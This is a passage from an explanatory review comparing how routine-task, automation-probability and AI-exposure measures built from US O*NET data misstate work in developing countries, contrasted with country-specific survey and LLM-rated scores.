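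The gap in average RTI between the richest countries and both groups of developing countries grew by about 10 per cent when measured with country-specific scores, but hardly changed with US scores from O\*NET. Das and Hilgenstock had also used US scores but found that the gap narrowed. US scores can therefore produce different trends depending on the index, and a likely reason is that the indices treat farming differently.

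The third row of the table shows where the world's least routine jobs are. Lewandowski and colleagues ranked all jobs in the 87 countries by RTI at the end of the period. They called the lowest quarter non-routine and the highest quarter routine, then applied the same cutoffs to 2000. High-income countries had 60 per cent of the non-routine workers in 2000 and 53 per cent in 2017, although they had only 24 per cent of all workers in 2017. With O\*NET scores, low- and middle-income countries had overtaken high-income countries in their share of non-routine workers by 2017.

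Lewandowski and colleagues call the O\*NET result implausible, but the reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. If a quarter of all workers are non-routine and 53 per cent of those are in high-income countries, then about 55 per cent of workers in high-income countries are non-routine, against 15 or 16 per cent elsewhere. Poorer countries have many more workers, so they would have the majority of non-routine workers if their rate were one percentage point higher. The large difference in rates is more informative than which group has the majority.

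In a further analysis, Lewandowski and colleagues let the scores change over time. They estimated earlier scores by putting each country's income, schooling and internet use from 2001–05 into the equations, then moved gradually from these scores to the later ones. The estimate for 2010 gives equal weight to both. With these changing scores, routine work declines faster everywhere, but still more slowly in the poorest group, and that group's gap with the richest countries grows by 40 per cent instead of 10.

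This result deserves less confidence than the one with fixed scores. Nobody asked the same questions in 2003, so the estimates assume that differences between countries today show how work changes as a country develops. In the equations, any spread of the internet also lowers the estimate of routine work, although the survey data show no such link at the low levels of computer use common in poor countries in the early 2000s. Lewandowski and colleagues treat these estimates as complementary to their main results.

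### How much of the gap is within occupations?

Lewandowski and colleagues used a shift-share decomposition to see how much of the gap comes from the mix of occupations and how much from differences within them. It works like the decomposition by Caunedo and colleagues, but compares each group of countries with the richest one instead of the average:

gap = between-occupation effect + within-occupation effect + interaction

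These terms correspond to the employment, task and cross effects in the earlier study. The within-occupation effect accounts for about 40 per cent of the gap between the richest countries and each of the two groups of developing countries. A researcher using US scores would miss this part of the gap, even with perfect employment data.

For the poorest group, the interaction accounts for another 11 per cent, meaning that occupations that are more routine than in the richest countries also tend to be more common. Lewandowski and colleagues say this fits the theory that poorer countries specialise in routine work through trade. Farming could explain it instead, since it is far more common in poor countries and the equations predict that it is more routine there. The farm scores come from only 44 observations, so this part of the result is especially uncertain.

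### Why do others find a similar decline everywhere?

Caunedo and colleagues also used scores that differ between countries, but found that routine work had declined by similar amounts in rich and poor countries. They studied 42 countries between 2006 and 2015 and, like Lewandowski and colleagues in their main analysis, kept each occupation's score fixed over time. On average, routine cognitive work fell by 0.04 standard deviations (measured across US occupations) and routine manual work by 0.05, while analytical work rose by 0.04 and interpersonal work by 0.05. None of these changes was clearly related to national income.

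These changes are small. A fall of 0.04 is about a fifteenth of the estimated gap in routine cognitive work between the United States and a country with 8 per cent of US income per person.

Caunedo and colleagues found no evidence that the decline differed between rich and poor countries, but they could easily have missed a slower decline in poor ones. The point estimate for routine cognitive work implies that the fall was 0.02 smaller in a country with 8 per cent of US income than in the United States. The margin of error allows a difference of up to about 0.065, which is more than the average fall.

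The studies differ in other ways that could lead to different results. Caunedo and colleagues measured each kind of task separately, while Lewandowski and colleagues combined them into RTI, which also falls when analytical or interpersonal work grows. Caunedo and colleagues' study period starts six years later, because employment data for many countries had sudden jumps in the early 2000s. They used only broad occupational groups, which can hide moves between more detailed occupations. Data for only nine of their 42 countries came from STEP, so they had few poor countries to compare with the rest.

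Caunedo and colleagues object to using GDP per capita to construct task scores. Their objection is weak against the survey study of 47 countries but stronger against the predicted scores. If an equation uses income to predict how routine a job is, some of the relationship between income and routine work comes from the equation. This affects the size of the measured gap between rich and poor countries more directly than the trend, because the scores in the main analysis do not change over time.

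The most important difference may be that Caunedo and colleagues left out farming. Suppose that farmers fall from 50 to 40 per cent of a country's workers, professionals rise from 10 to 13 per cent, and everyone else rises from 40 to 47 per cent. Professionals have an RTI of −0.5 and the other non-farm workers 0.9. The change in average RTI then depends on how a researcher treats farmers:

| Treatment of farmers | Average before | Average after | Change |
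|---|---|---|---|
| Very low score (−1.5) | −0.44 | −0.24 | 0.20 |
| Moderate score (0.5) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Left out | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

The same country appears to gain routine work, keep the same amount or lose it. These results match the pattern in the three studies: a rise with the Autor–Dorn index, almost no change in the poorest group with country-specific scores, and a small fall without farmers. The numbers are invented, so they do not prove that farming explains the disagreement, but the example shows that all three findings could correctly describe one trend. Lewandowski and colleagues could test whether farming is the explanation by repeating their calculation without farmers, starting in 2006.

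The studies also disagree about causes. In most of the 42 countries, over 90 per cent of the change in occupations happened within industries, rather than because some industries grew faster than others. Caunedo and colleagues conclude that technology is reducing demand for routine occupations worldwide. That is plausible for non-farm work, but better education could have a similar effect if it makes professionals easier to hire in every industry. The calculation also leaves out the move out of farming, which is the largest change in many poor countries.

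### Do local scores change the results for individual countries?

Eleven country studies organised by UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, offer a closer comparison. Gradín, Lewandowski and colleagues (2023), in *Tasks, Skills, and Institutions*, bring together their results for two periods, roughly the 2000s and the 2010s. In three countries the trend in average RTI depended on the scores:

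| Country and period | Country-specific scores | O\*NET scores |
|---|---|---|
| India, 2000s | Fell | Rose |
| Tunisia, 2010s, paid employees | Rose | Fell |
| Indonesia, 2010s | Roughly constant | Fell |

Using O\*NET scores made the trend in Tunisia and Indonesia look more like that in rich countries, as it did for the poorest group in the 87-country study. In India it did the opposite, so US scores do not always exaggerate de-routinisation. India and Tunisia have no task survey of their own, and their country-specific scores appear to be estimates from the prediction equations, so the comparison for these two countries does not appear to test US scores against measured local ones.

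The country studies also tested whether employment and pay grew faster or slower in more routine occupations. Nine of them used both sets of scores, which gives 36 comparisons over the two periods. The two sets led to the same broad result in 24 of these, and one never showed a clear rise where the other showed a clear fall. But in 17 of the 24, both sets showed no clear relationship. Such agreement is weak evidence that the scores are interchangeable, since a test with few occupations can easily miss a real relationship.

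The choice between O\*NET and country-specific scores can change a researcher's conclusion. In India in the 2010s, O\*NET scores show employment declining in more routine occupations, as the theory predicts, but country-specific scores show it growing most in the least and most routine occupations. In Chile, the country-specific scores fit the theory, while the O\*NET scores show growth at both ends.

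The tests for job polarisation rank occupations by their initial pay, so the choice of scores cannot affect them. Gradín and colleagues report that employment grew towards both ends of the pay scale in Indonesia, China and Bangladesh in the 2000s, and in Brazil, India and Peru in the 2010s. Middle-paid jobs grew fastest in Brazil and Peru in the 2000s, and in Bangladesh in the 2010s. The other cases showed no clear pattern. Polarisation has therefore not been the general trend in developing countries that it was in Western Europe.

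With both sets of scores, pay grew faster in more routine occupations in India and Brazil in the 2000s and in Tunisia and Chile in the 2010s. This fits the routine-task theory poorly, because pay in those occupations should have lagged if machines were replacing routine workers. Rising minimum wages may be one reason for the faster growth, and a large public works programme may have contributed in India. By contrast, the World Bank had found that pay rose more in non-routine occupations between 2005 and 2011 in 12 of 16 mostly developing countries.

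Routine work also seems to have had a limited role in wage inequality. Gradín and colleagues find that inequality changed mainly because pay changed for given kinds of workers, and that the extra pay for education mattered more than the extra pay for non-routine work. Changes in pay for routine work raised inequality in Ghana, China and Indonesia in the 2010s but lowered it in several other cases, including Chile and India. They report this breakdown only for country-specific scores, so it does not show whether US scores would have led to a different conclusion. Lewandowski and colleagues expect that they might, by overstating the importance of technology.

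## Does a high routine score mean that a job can be automated in a poorer country?

A high routine score does not by itself mean that a job can be automated in a poorer country. Even if the work follows clear rules, an employer has to know whether a machine would work in that office or factory and whether it would cost less than the people it replaces. Researchers who use a US score to predict automation rely on a single number to answer all of these questions. The score worked fairly well within the United States, where areas with more routine work adopted computers faster, but those areas all had American wages and suppliers.

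### When does a machine pay for itself?

Suppose a machine costs $10,000 a year and does all the work of one packer. A factory that buys it saves $25,000 a year in a country where packers earn $35,000, but loses $7,000 a year in one where they earn $3,000. The packing is equally routine in both countries, and the machine does it equally well.

More generally, a machine pays for itself if

number of workers it replaces × annual wage > annual cost of the machine

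At a wage of $3,000, the machine would have to replace four packers instead of one, or its cost would have to fall below $3,000.

The machine may also cost more in the poorer country. For example, a machine that sells for about $43,300 and lasts five years costs a firm $10,000 a year if it borrows at 5 per cent, but about $14,500 if it borrows at 20 per cent. Power cuts add to the cost, because the machine can't replace workers while it is idle. The Pathways Commission's *Skill needs for the future* (2019), a study of digital technology in developing economies, starts its list of priorities with cheaper capital, energy and finance, followed by basic infrastructure such as a reliable power supply.

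Low wages protect bookkeepers from software much less than they protect packers from robots, because software can be cheap. If a bookkeeping app costs $240 a year, it pays for itself in the poorer country by saving 8 per cent of a $3,000 salary, or about three hours of work a week. In the richer country it has to save only a quarter of an hour. An app that adds up columns and prints invoices could realistically save three hours a week, so it can still be worth buying in the poorer country, provided the employer has some other use for the time.

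Even a profitable machine may take a long time to arrive. A policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative (2025) argues that many countries fell behind in earlier technological revolutions partly because their firms and workers could not fully absorb the new technology. Exposure is the degree to which a technology could do or change a job's tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that most measures of exposure assess whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal and social factors that decide how likely and how fast it is.

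### Why the errors can point in opposite directions

Judging by the surveys of workers, US scores understate how routine the work of managers, professionals and technicians is in poorer countries, and so how much of it a machine could in principle take over. But they may overstate how much of that work it would pay to automate. An invented accountant shows how the two errors combine:

| | United States | Poorer country, costly automation | Poorer country, cheaper automation |
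|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on routine tasks | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of that work it pays to automate | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of time it pays to automate | 24% | 15% | 30% |

A researcher who applies the American figures to the poorer country gets 24 per cent. This is too high if automation is costly there and too low if it is cheaper, even though the error about the accountant's tasks is the same in both cases. The survey studies correct only the task scores. Doing that here would give 50% × 80% = 40 per cent, which is further from the truth than 24 per cent in both cases.

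The two errors can also have a common cause, because work may stay routine where automating it isn't profitable. A high RTI based on local surveys may then be a sign that automation has been unprofitable so far, rather than that it is about to happen. It does mean that more work is left to automate if wages rise or software gets cheaper.

### Could machines do two thirds of all jobs?

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* gives the best-known estimate for developing countries. It estimates that two thirds of all jobs there could be susceptible to automation in the coming decades "from a pure technological standpoint", compared with 50 to 60 per cent in the United States and Europe.

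The estimate relies on *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 American occupations and judged whether computers could do each one. They then used an algorithm to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, giving each a probability of automation based on how much it involves tasks that are hard to automate, such as persuading people, being original or working in a cramped space. Frey and Osborne counted finger dexterity as an obstacle to automation, whereas Autor and Dorn count it as a sign of routine work, so a high Autor–Dorn score and a high probability of automation are not the same thing even in the United States.

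The World Bank assigned these American probabilities to occupations in other countries and averaged them, weighting each occupation by its share of the country's employment. This assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country and that those tasks are equally easy to automate everywhere. Poorer countries get higher figures only because a larger share of their workers are in occupations with a high probability of automation.

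*Speech by World Bank President Jim Yong Kim* (Kim, 2016) gave automation estimates of 69 per cent for India, 77 per cent for China and 85 per cent for Ethiopia. The Ethiopian figure looks especially doubtful. About 70 per cent of workers in Ethiopia were farmers at the time. If the estimate covers them all, the average probability of automation for farm work must have been at least 79 per cent, even if every other job was certain to be automated. Yet the Autor–Dorn index ranks farmers among the least routine workers.

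The World Bank published a second set of figures that accounted for slow adoption as well as technical feasibility. It based the adjustment on how long earlier technologies had taken to spread in poorer countries. It also noted that low wages make automation less profitable, and that only about a third of urban workers in the developing countries it had surveyed used digital technology at work. It did not expect automation to cause large net job losses in most developing countries in the short term.

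The adjustment is sensible but crude. It accounts only for a delay in automation, but some jobs may never be automated unless wages rise a great deal. If the same delay applies to every occupation in a country, the adjustment also lowers the national figure without changing which jobs look most at risk.

Kim (2017) soon left out these qualifications, telling journalists in *Opening Remarks by World Bank Group President Jim Yong Kim* that two thirds of existing jobs in developing countries "will be wiped out by automation". Brookings' *Jobs and Automation* (2017) was more careful, giving African figures with and without the adoption lag and explaining that low wages would probably hold automation back. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2019* concluded that fears of robots taking people's jobs were on balance unfounded.

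### What happens when researchers score workers instead of occupations?

Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeper the same probability of automation, so their estimates, like the Autor–Dorn index, don't capture differences within an occupation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Future of Work in Developing Economies* makes the general point that breaking jobs into their parts is more informative than estimating the effects of automation by occupation.

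In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities varied with the tasks that American workers reported in PIAAC. They used this relationship to predict a probability for each worker in 21 OECD countries. On average, 9 per cent of jobs had a probability above 70 per cent, Frey and Osborne's threshold for high risk. Frey and Osborne had put 47 per cent of American jobs above it. In a 2017 follow-up, Arntz and colleagues compared the two methods on the same American data, and the share at high risk fell from 38 to 9 per cent when they allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation.

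Some of the drop comes from counting only jobs above a cutoff, here a 70 per cent probability of automation. If ten bookkeepers are in an occupation with a probability of 75 per cent, the occupational method puts all ten at high risk. If a survey shows that five of them have a probability of 85 per cent and five have 65 per cent, only five are at high risk, although the average is still 75. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini found in *Automation, skills use and training* (2018) that 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries were above the 70 per cent cutoff and another 32 per cent were between 50 and 70. A small change in the cutoff could therefore greatly change the share of jobs counted as high risk.

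The difference between the World Bank's estimate of two thirds and the estimate of 9 per cent can't be attributed to worker-level data alone. The World Bank averaged the probabilities instead of counting jobs above a cutoff, so in the bookkeeping example its figure would be 75 per cent with or without worker-level data. The two estimates also cover different countries. Nedelkoska and Quintini's figures ranged from 6 per cent in Norway to 33 per cent in Slovakia, and their sample contained no low-income countries.

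Scoring individual workers roughly corrects for differences in the tasks people do, but not for differences in wages or the price of machines. Arntz and colleagues used American data to estimate which tasks go with a high probability of automation, then assumed that the same tasks were equally automatable elsewhere. This assumption may be acceptable for Germany, but not for Ghana, where a worker can report the same tasks as an American and cost a tenth as much.

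### The same task in 124 economies

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) kept the tasks the same in every country and let the prospects for automating them vary. They gave a large language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a short description of a task from O\*NET and the name of a country, and asked whether employers there could automate the task. They repeated this for 18,797 tasks in 124 economies, which have about 99 per cent of the world's population and output. This produced 2.33 million answers.

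The instructions told the model to consider ordinary workplaces in that country around 2026 and to disregard pilot projects and unusually advanced firms. It had to choose one of four levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Technology cannot credibly reduce the labour the task needs |
| 1 | Technology may help, but people do about as much of the work as before |
| 2 | Technology can take over a meaningful part of the task, with people still central |
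| 3 | Technology can take over most of the task |

Garg and colleagues count a task as exposed if it is at level 2 or 3, which means the technology is good enough and cheap enough that typical employers would use less labour. The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China.

Exposure generally rises with income, whereas the World Bank's unadjusted figures showed more jobs at risk in poorer countries. Garg and colleagues count tasks and the World Bank counted jobs, but one would expect the pattern to reverse after accounting for costs. China ranks highest, above every richer country, so income is not the only factor.

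Garg and colleagues then checked what would happen if a researcher used the American answers for every country. In low-income countries, 43.2 per cent of all task-country pairs count as exposed under the US benchmark but not under the local one, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income countries. The 43.2 per cent understates the error because it is a share of all tasks, including those that aren't exposed in the United States. No country has more than 61.6 per cent of its tasks exposed, so at least 70 per cent of the tasks exposed in the United States (43.2 / 61.6) are not exposed in the average low-income country.

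The ranking of occupations changes less than the overall level. The median rank correlation between a country's occupations and the American ones is 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income countries. If scores follow a bell curve, the two rankings agree on which of two occupations is more exposed about nine times out of ten in rich countries and nearly four times out of five in poor ones. In the poorest countries, US-based and local rankings of routine work matched less well than these automation rankings. That mismatch came from differences in the work people do, while Garg and colleagues measured differences in whether the work can be automated. A US ranking of automation risk applied to a poor country therefore probably contains both errors.

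### Clerks and machine operators

Clerks and machine operators both have high routine scores, but Garg and colleagues find that clerical jobs are exposed to automation even in low-income countries, while the exposure of plant operators and manufacturing rises with a country's income. Cost probably explains the difference. Software that processes payments is cheap to copy, but a robot costs roughly the same wherever a factory installs it.

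The kinds of technology involved fit this explanation. Ordinary rule-following software could do more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries, such as applying payroll rules, and about a quarter in high-income countries. Robots and other machinery account for roughly 5 per cent of exposed tasks in low-income countries and 25 per cent in high-income ones.

Some institutions in developing countries have automated clerical work. The World Bank reported in 2016 that new computer systems at Pakistan's central bank had made 3,000 of its 12,000 employees redundant, and that Indonesia's Treasury had reassigned or redefined the jobs of about 5,000 of its 8,000 staff after moving budgeting online. But both are large public institutions with formal records, unlike a trader whose bookkeeper works from a paper ledger.

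Whether a task can be automated seems to depend a good deal on records. The model also gave a short reason for each answer, and Garg and colleagues compared the reasons for tasks that were exposed in one country but not in another. Machinery, structured records and digital systems came up more often in the reasons for exposure, while local knowledge and personal trust came up more often in the reasons against it. For example, checking who owns a piece of land is easier to automate if there is a formal registry than if the answer depends on what a local official remembers. The rules could be equally clear in both places, but a program cannot apply them to information that nobody has written down. The reasons come from the same model as the answers, so they suggest hypotheses but are not evidence of causes.

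Automation can replace workers in an exposed task or make them more productive, so exposure alone doesn't show whether workers lose out. Garg and colleagues also had the model classify which effect would dominate in each task. For roughly half of the exposed tasks, it could be either, depending on how firms organise the work. Among the rest, tasks where replacement would dominate outnumber those where productivity gains would in every country, and the imbalance tends to be greatest in poorer ones. So a low-income country may have few exposed tasks, but technology is more likely to replace labour in them than in a richer country's exposed tasks.

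### Do the scores predict what firms use?

Garg and colleagues tested their scores against a World Bank survey of the technology that firms use for common business functions, from handwritten records to specialised digital systems. The test covers 12 countries, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Ghana and Kenya. They predicted how advanced each country's technology was from data on the other eleven, first using industry scores that were the same for every country, then using country-specific scores.

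| | Same scores everywhere | Country-specific scores |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prediction error | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| Share of variation explained | 35% | 50% |

The country-specific scores gave better predictions than the fixed scores in 11 of the 12 countries. But the fixed scores are the same for Ethiopia and South Korea, so almost any measure that rises with income might have improved the predictions. A stricter test would have compared the country-specific scores with the fixed scores plus GDP per capita.

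When Garg and colleagues removed the average differences between countries, industries and business functions, the remaining differences in the scores explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in firms' technology. The scores therefore seem to reflect that Ethiopian firms use simpler technology than Korean ones, but not which Ethiopian industries are unusually advanced for Ethiopia.

A second test used the share of European firms that report using AI. It was harder in one respect, because the comparison model already accounted for each country's readiness for AI. Adding the country-specific scores reduced the typical error from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points and improved the predictions in 19 of 23 countries. Again the improvement came from broad differences between countries and sectors. Once Garg and colleagues had removed the country and sector averages, the correlation between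 the scores and AI use was −0.30, when it should have been positive. The test also covers only Europe, so it can't show whether the scores predict AI use in poor countries.

The best evidence on particular kinds of work comes from the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, in 95 countries. People tend to use it relatively more for activities that score higher in their country. The association is modest for broad activities (a standardised coefficient of 0.19, where 1 would be a one-for-one relationship) and tiny for individual tasks (0.02). These results justify some confidence in the finding that much less work can be automated in low-income countries, but not in the label for one task in one country.

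### How much can we trust a model's answers?

The model received only the name of the country, with no data on wages, interest rates or the price of equipment, so its answers depend on what it had learned about that country in training. Its answers for Ghana may reflect a lot of information about conditions there, or mostly a generalization that poor countries automate less. Garg and colleagues found that GDP per capita and internet use were the best predictors of a country's exposure, which is consistent with either explanation.

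Garg and colleagues repeated the exercise with a second model, and 95 per cent of its answers were within one level of the original, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The two models agreed on whether a task was exposed in 75 per cent of cases. They would have agreed in about 51 per cent if each had randomly labelled 41 per cent of tasks as exposed, the actual share across all countries. The researchers also warn that agreement between models may only mean that they make the same mistakes.

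Their scores for American occupations have a correlation of 0.45 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so researchers disagree about which jobs can be automated even in the United States, before adjusting for other countries. This need not mean that either measure is flawed, since technology changed a great deal between 2013 and 2026 and Frey and Osborne did not consider cost in the same way.

The other main limitation is that Garg and colleagues kept the American task list, O\*NET. They assume that accountants in Accra and Chicago have the same tasks, and that only the number an employer could automate differs. O\*NET also leaves out tasks that exist mainly in informal or locally organised work, such as deciding which neighbours can buy on credit. Their national figures count tasks, not the hours people spend on them, so the 3.3 per cent for South Sudan does not estimate the share of jobs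 or working time at risk.

Garg and colleagues therefore correct for local conditions but not for local tasks, and the survey studies do the reverse. To estimate how much of a Ghanaian accountant's week is worth automating, a researcher would need to ask accountants in Ghana how they spend their time, then find out what they earn, whether their clients keep digital records, and what software costs there.

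## Do measures of exposure to AI have the same problem?

Most of them do. Researchers usually score each occupation's exposure to AI once, often from descriptions of American jobs, and apply that score to everyone in the occupation worldwide. Judging by a study that scored workers from their own answers, this makes work in poorer countries look more exposed than it is. The Autor–Dorn index is an even worse guide to AI exposure, because Autor and Dorn built it to explain the effects of a different technology.

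### Why RTI is a poor guide to AI

The index counts analysis and judgement as non-routine, but current AI systems write reports, analyse data and program computers. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024) point out in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, a study of Latin America, that these systems can also do part of the work of doctors, lawyers and software engineers. The Autor–Dorn index ranks physicians and computer systems analysts among the least routine high-skill occupations.

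The problem comes mainly from the abstract score. Planning and mathematics lower a job's RTI, but AI can now do a lot of both. A high manual score also lowers RTI, but the index still works reasonably well for manual work, since a chatbot can't clean a room. A systems analyst and a cleaner can therefore both have a low RTI, although only the analyst's work is highly exposed to AI.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three language models rate about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on features that should make them easier or harder for AI, such as how much digital training data exists. Management, science and engineering scored highest for exposure, and maintenance, farming and construction lowest. Across 681 occupations, exposure rose with routine cognitive work and fell with routine manual work, but both links were weak. A difference of one standard deviation in either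 kind of routine work was associated with a difference of only about 0.05 on the exposure scale, which runs from 0 to 2, partly because Schaal held several other AI indices constant.

Clerical jobs score high on both RTI and measures of AI exposure. The International Labour Organization's global index, published in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), shows that clerical occupations are the most exposed to generative AI. A researcher who used RTI as a stand-in for AI exposure would correctly rate clerks as highly exposed, but would overstate the exposure of machine operators and understate that of professionals. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several recent exposure measures and found that they converge in rating high-wage jobs as highly exposed, whereas routine work was most common in the middle of the pay scale.

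### One score for every country

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published one of the most widely used indices of AI exposure in 2021. They linked ten uses of AI, including translation, image recognition and strategy games, to the 52 abilities that O\*NET rates for each occupation. This gave each ability an exposure score between 0 and 1, such as 0.84 for memorisation and 0.26 for explosive strength. An occupation is highly exposed if its most important abilities have high scores.

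The index is older than ChatGPT, but its ranking of jobs has held up well. Across broad American occupations, it has a correlation of 0.95 with a newer index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who assessed whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The larger problem abroad is that O\*NET describes American jobs. Using the index in Ghana assumes that a Ghanaian accountant needs the same abilities to the same degree as an American one.

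*Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), an influential study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, makes this assumption. It uses data on individual workers in the United States, Britain, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa, and adjusts a standard exposure measure for whether AI is more likely to help workers or replace them. Before this adjustment, exposure was higher in the United States and Britain because more people there are managers and professionals. The data could show who works in each occupation, but not whether a Brazilian manager does the same work as a British one.

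In a later IMF note, Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI affects about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide (cited in Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026, *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*). This figure measures exposure and depends on the same assumption about occupations.

Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues criticise the reliance on O\*NET, and their ILO index does not use American task descriptions. They started with Poland's national classification, which lists 29,753 tasks in about 2,500 occupations. They drew a sample of 2,861 tasks and asked 1,640 Polish workers how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own broad occupational group. Polish and international experts reviewed a selection of the answers. The researchers used the results to build an AI model, which scored the remaining tasks and then the shorter task lists in ISCO-08, so that the index could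 cover other countries.

This removes the American descriptions but keeps the assumption that an occupation is the same everywhere. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues chose to measure what is technically feasible regardless of national conditions, so an office clerk in Malawi has the same score as one in Poland. But they regard Poland as representing the upper end of automation potential because internet access there is so widespread.

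With these common scores, 34 per cent of workers in high-income countries are in occupations with some exposure, compared with 11 per cent in low-income countries. The whole difference comes from the mix of occupations, which can vary widely between countries. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) apply the ILO scores to 141 countries. They report that office and knowledge-intensive occupations make up 61 per cent of employment in the United States, 14 per cent in India and 5 per cent in Mozambique. They acknowledge that their method treats an occupation as equally exposed in every country.

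New indices still start from American tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), for example, improves on counting every task equally by giving more weight to tasks that take up more of a job. But the weights come from O\*NET's surveys, so they describe how Americans divide their time.

### Measuring exposure from workers' answers

*Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) adapts Felten's index so that the score depends on what each worker does. It covers 53 countries, using the same kind of survey data as the earlier research on routine work: PIAAC (including its second cycle), STEP, and a Chinese urban survey from 2016 and 2023.

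The surveys don't ask about O\*NET abilities such as written expression, so Lewandowski and colleagues had to infer them. They selected 18 PIAAC questions, including whether people supervise others, how often they give presentations, how often they solve long problems, and how often they use email or spreadsheets. For each ability, they then ran a regression on American workers:

importance of the ability in the worker's occupation = sum of the effects of the worker's answers + error

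The left-hand side comes from O\*NET and is the same for everyone in a two-digit occupation, while the survey answers on the right differ between workers. Each possible answer has its own effect, so moving from "never" to "monthly" can have a different effect from moving from "weekly" to "daily". Lewandowski and colleagues kept 35 of the 52 abilities, dropping those that had both little connection with AI and a poor match with the survey questions. Dropping them hardly matters, because an index built from the remaining 35 with O\*NET data has a correlation of 0.98 with the original.

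They then used the estimated effects to predict abilities from the answers of workers in any country, and combined the predictions:

worker's AI exposure = (1/n) × sum over abilities of [ AI score of the ability × predicted ability ]

Here n is the number of relevant abilities. Two invented accountants show how this works with only two abilities:

| | AI score of the ability | Accountant in Chicago | Accountant in Accra |
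|---|---|---|---|
| Written expression | 0.62 | 10 | 6 |
| Stamina | 0.32 | 2 | 4 |
| Exposure | | 3.42 | 2.50 |

For the Chicago accountant, the calculation is (0.62 × 10 + 0.32 × 2) / 2. The Accra accountant gives fewer presentations and sends fewer emails, so their predicted score for written expression and their exposure to AI are both lower. Felten's index would give both accountants the same score. The actual study rescales the scores so that the average American worker scores 0 and one unit is a US standard deviation.

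In the United States, the new measure has a correlation of 0.91 with the old one across two-digit occupations. Its correlation with Eloundou's index is 0.92. This is good evidence that 18 survey questions are enough to distinguish an exposed occupation from an unexposed one.

It is weaker evidence that the predicted scores can distinguish two accountants. The regression finds which answers are common in occupations that need a certain ability, and the formula then applies the result to people within one occupation. Americans in jobs with a lot of email tend to need good written expression. An accountant in Accra who writes letters on paper may need it just as much, but answering that they don't use email would lower their predicted score.

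### How much less exposed are poorer countries?

Average exposure in the poorest countries surveyed is about 0.5 US standard deviations below the American average using Felten's original scores, and about 0.8 below using workers' own answers. In a later version of the study, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2026) also report a gap of 0.8, but between low-income and high-income countries.

To check that the new questions had not caused the difference, Lewandowski and colleagues assigned each occupation its American survey score in every country. The results closely resembled those from Felten's index. The larger gap therefore comes from local workers' answers, as it did in an earlier study's check of routine work.

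US scores overstate how much analytical and interpersonal work managers and professionals do in poorer countries. Because more of this work means a lower RTI but a higher exposure to AI, US scores understate RTI and overstate AI exposure in these countries. Suppose professionals make up 20 per cent of a country's workers and have a US exposure score of 1 but a true local score of 0.4, while everyone else has a US and local score of −0.8. The average exposure is −0.44 using US scores, but the true average is −0.56.

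Lewandowski and colleagues decomposed each country's gap with the United States and found that differences in tasks within occupations accounted for 78 per cent of the variation between countries. The mix of occupations accounted for 31 per cent, and the interaction between the two for −9 per cent. The study's introduction combines these last two figures into 22 per cent.

The 78 per cent is only a rough estimate. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development* (2025), the study's first version, came out seven months earlier and put the share at about 47 per cent. The later figure also uses two-digit occupations, one of which contains both lawyers and musicians. If one country has more lawyers and another more musicians, that counts as a difference in tasks within an occupation. Still, it seems safe to say that using the same scores everywhere misses a large part of the variation.

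The surveys are also hard to compare because STEP collects less detail than PIAAC. Lewandowski and colleagues recalculated exposure using only the questions and answers available in STEP, then compared it with the version that uses the full detail in PIAAC. The rank correlation was 0.69 across countries and 0.72 across occupations within countries. These correlations are high enough to support a broad contrast between rich and poor countries, but not to determine which of two similar countries is more exposed.

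The gap in exposure with richer countries is largest among managers, professionals and technicians, as it was for routine work. Clerks are the most exposed group at every level of income. Among clerical, service and sales workers, exposure changes little with national income except in the richest countries, especially in Scandinavia, where it rises sharply. Among cleaners, labourers and others in elementary occupations, exposure does not vary consistently with income. Applying US scores to poorer countries therefore produces the largest errors for the occupations that those scores rate as most exposed.

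Exposure scores can also mislead about differences within a country. Using the ILO scores, Murugan and colleagues found that women are more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries, mainly because more of them have office and sales jobs. Lewandowski and colleagues also found that women are more exposed overall, by about 0.11 standard deviations compared with otherwise similar men. Within the same two-digit occupation, however, women are about 0.13 standard deviations less exposed. A score that is the same for everyone in an occupation reflects which occupations women work in but not how their work differs from men's within an occupation, so it probably exaggerates the gap.

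To cover countries without a survey, Lewandowski and colleagues predicted exposure from national income, schooling, internet use and similar data, as they had done for routine work. This added 55 countries, bringing the total to 108, which together have about 89 per cent of the world's employment. They made no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya.

They could combine these scores with employment data for 94 countries. High-income countries have 26 per cent of the workers in these data but 59 per cent of those in the most exposed quarter of jobs. About 57 per cent of their workers are therefore in that quarter, compared with about 10 per cent in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The surveys behind the scores leave out skilled farm workers, so the gap across all workers is probably wider.

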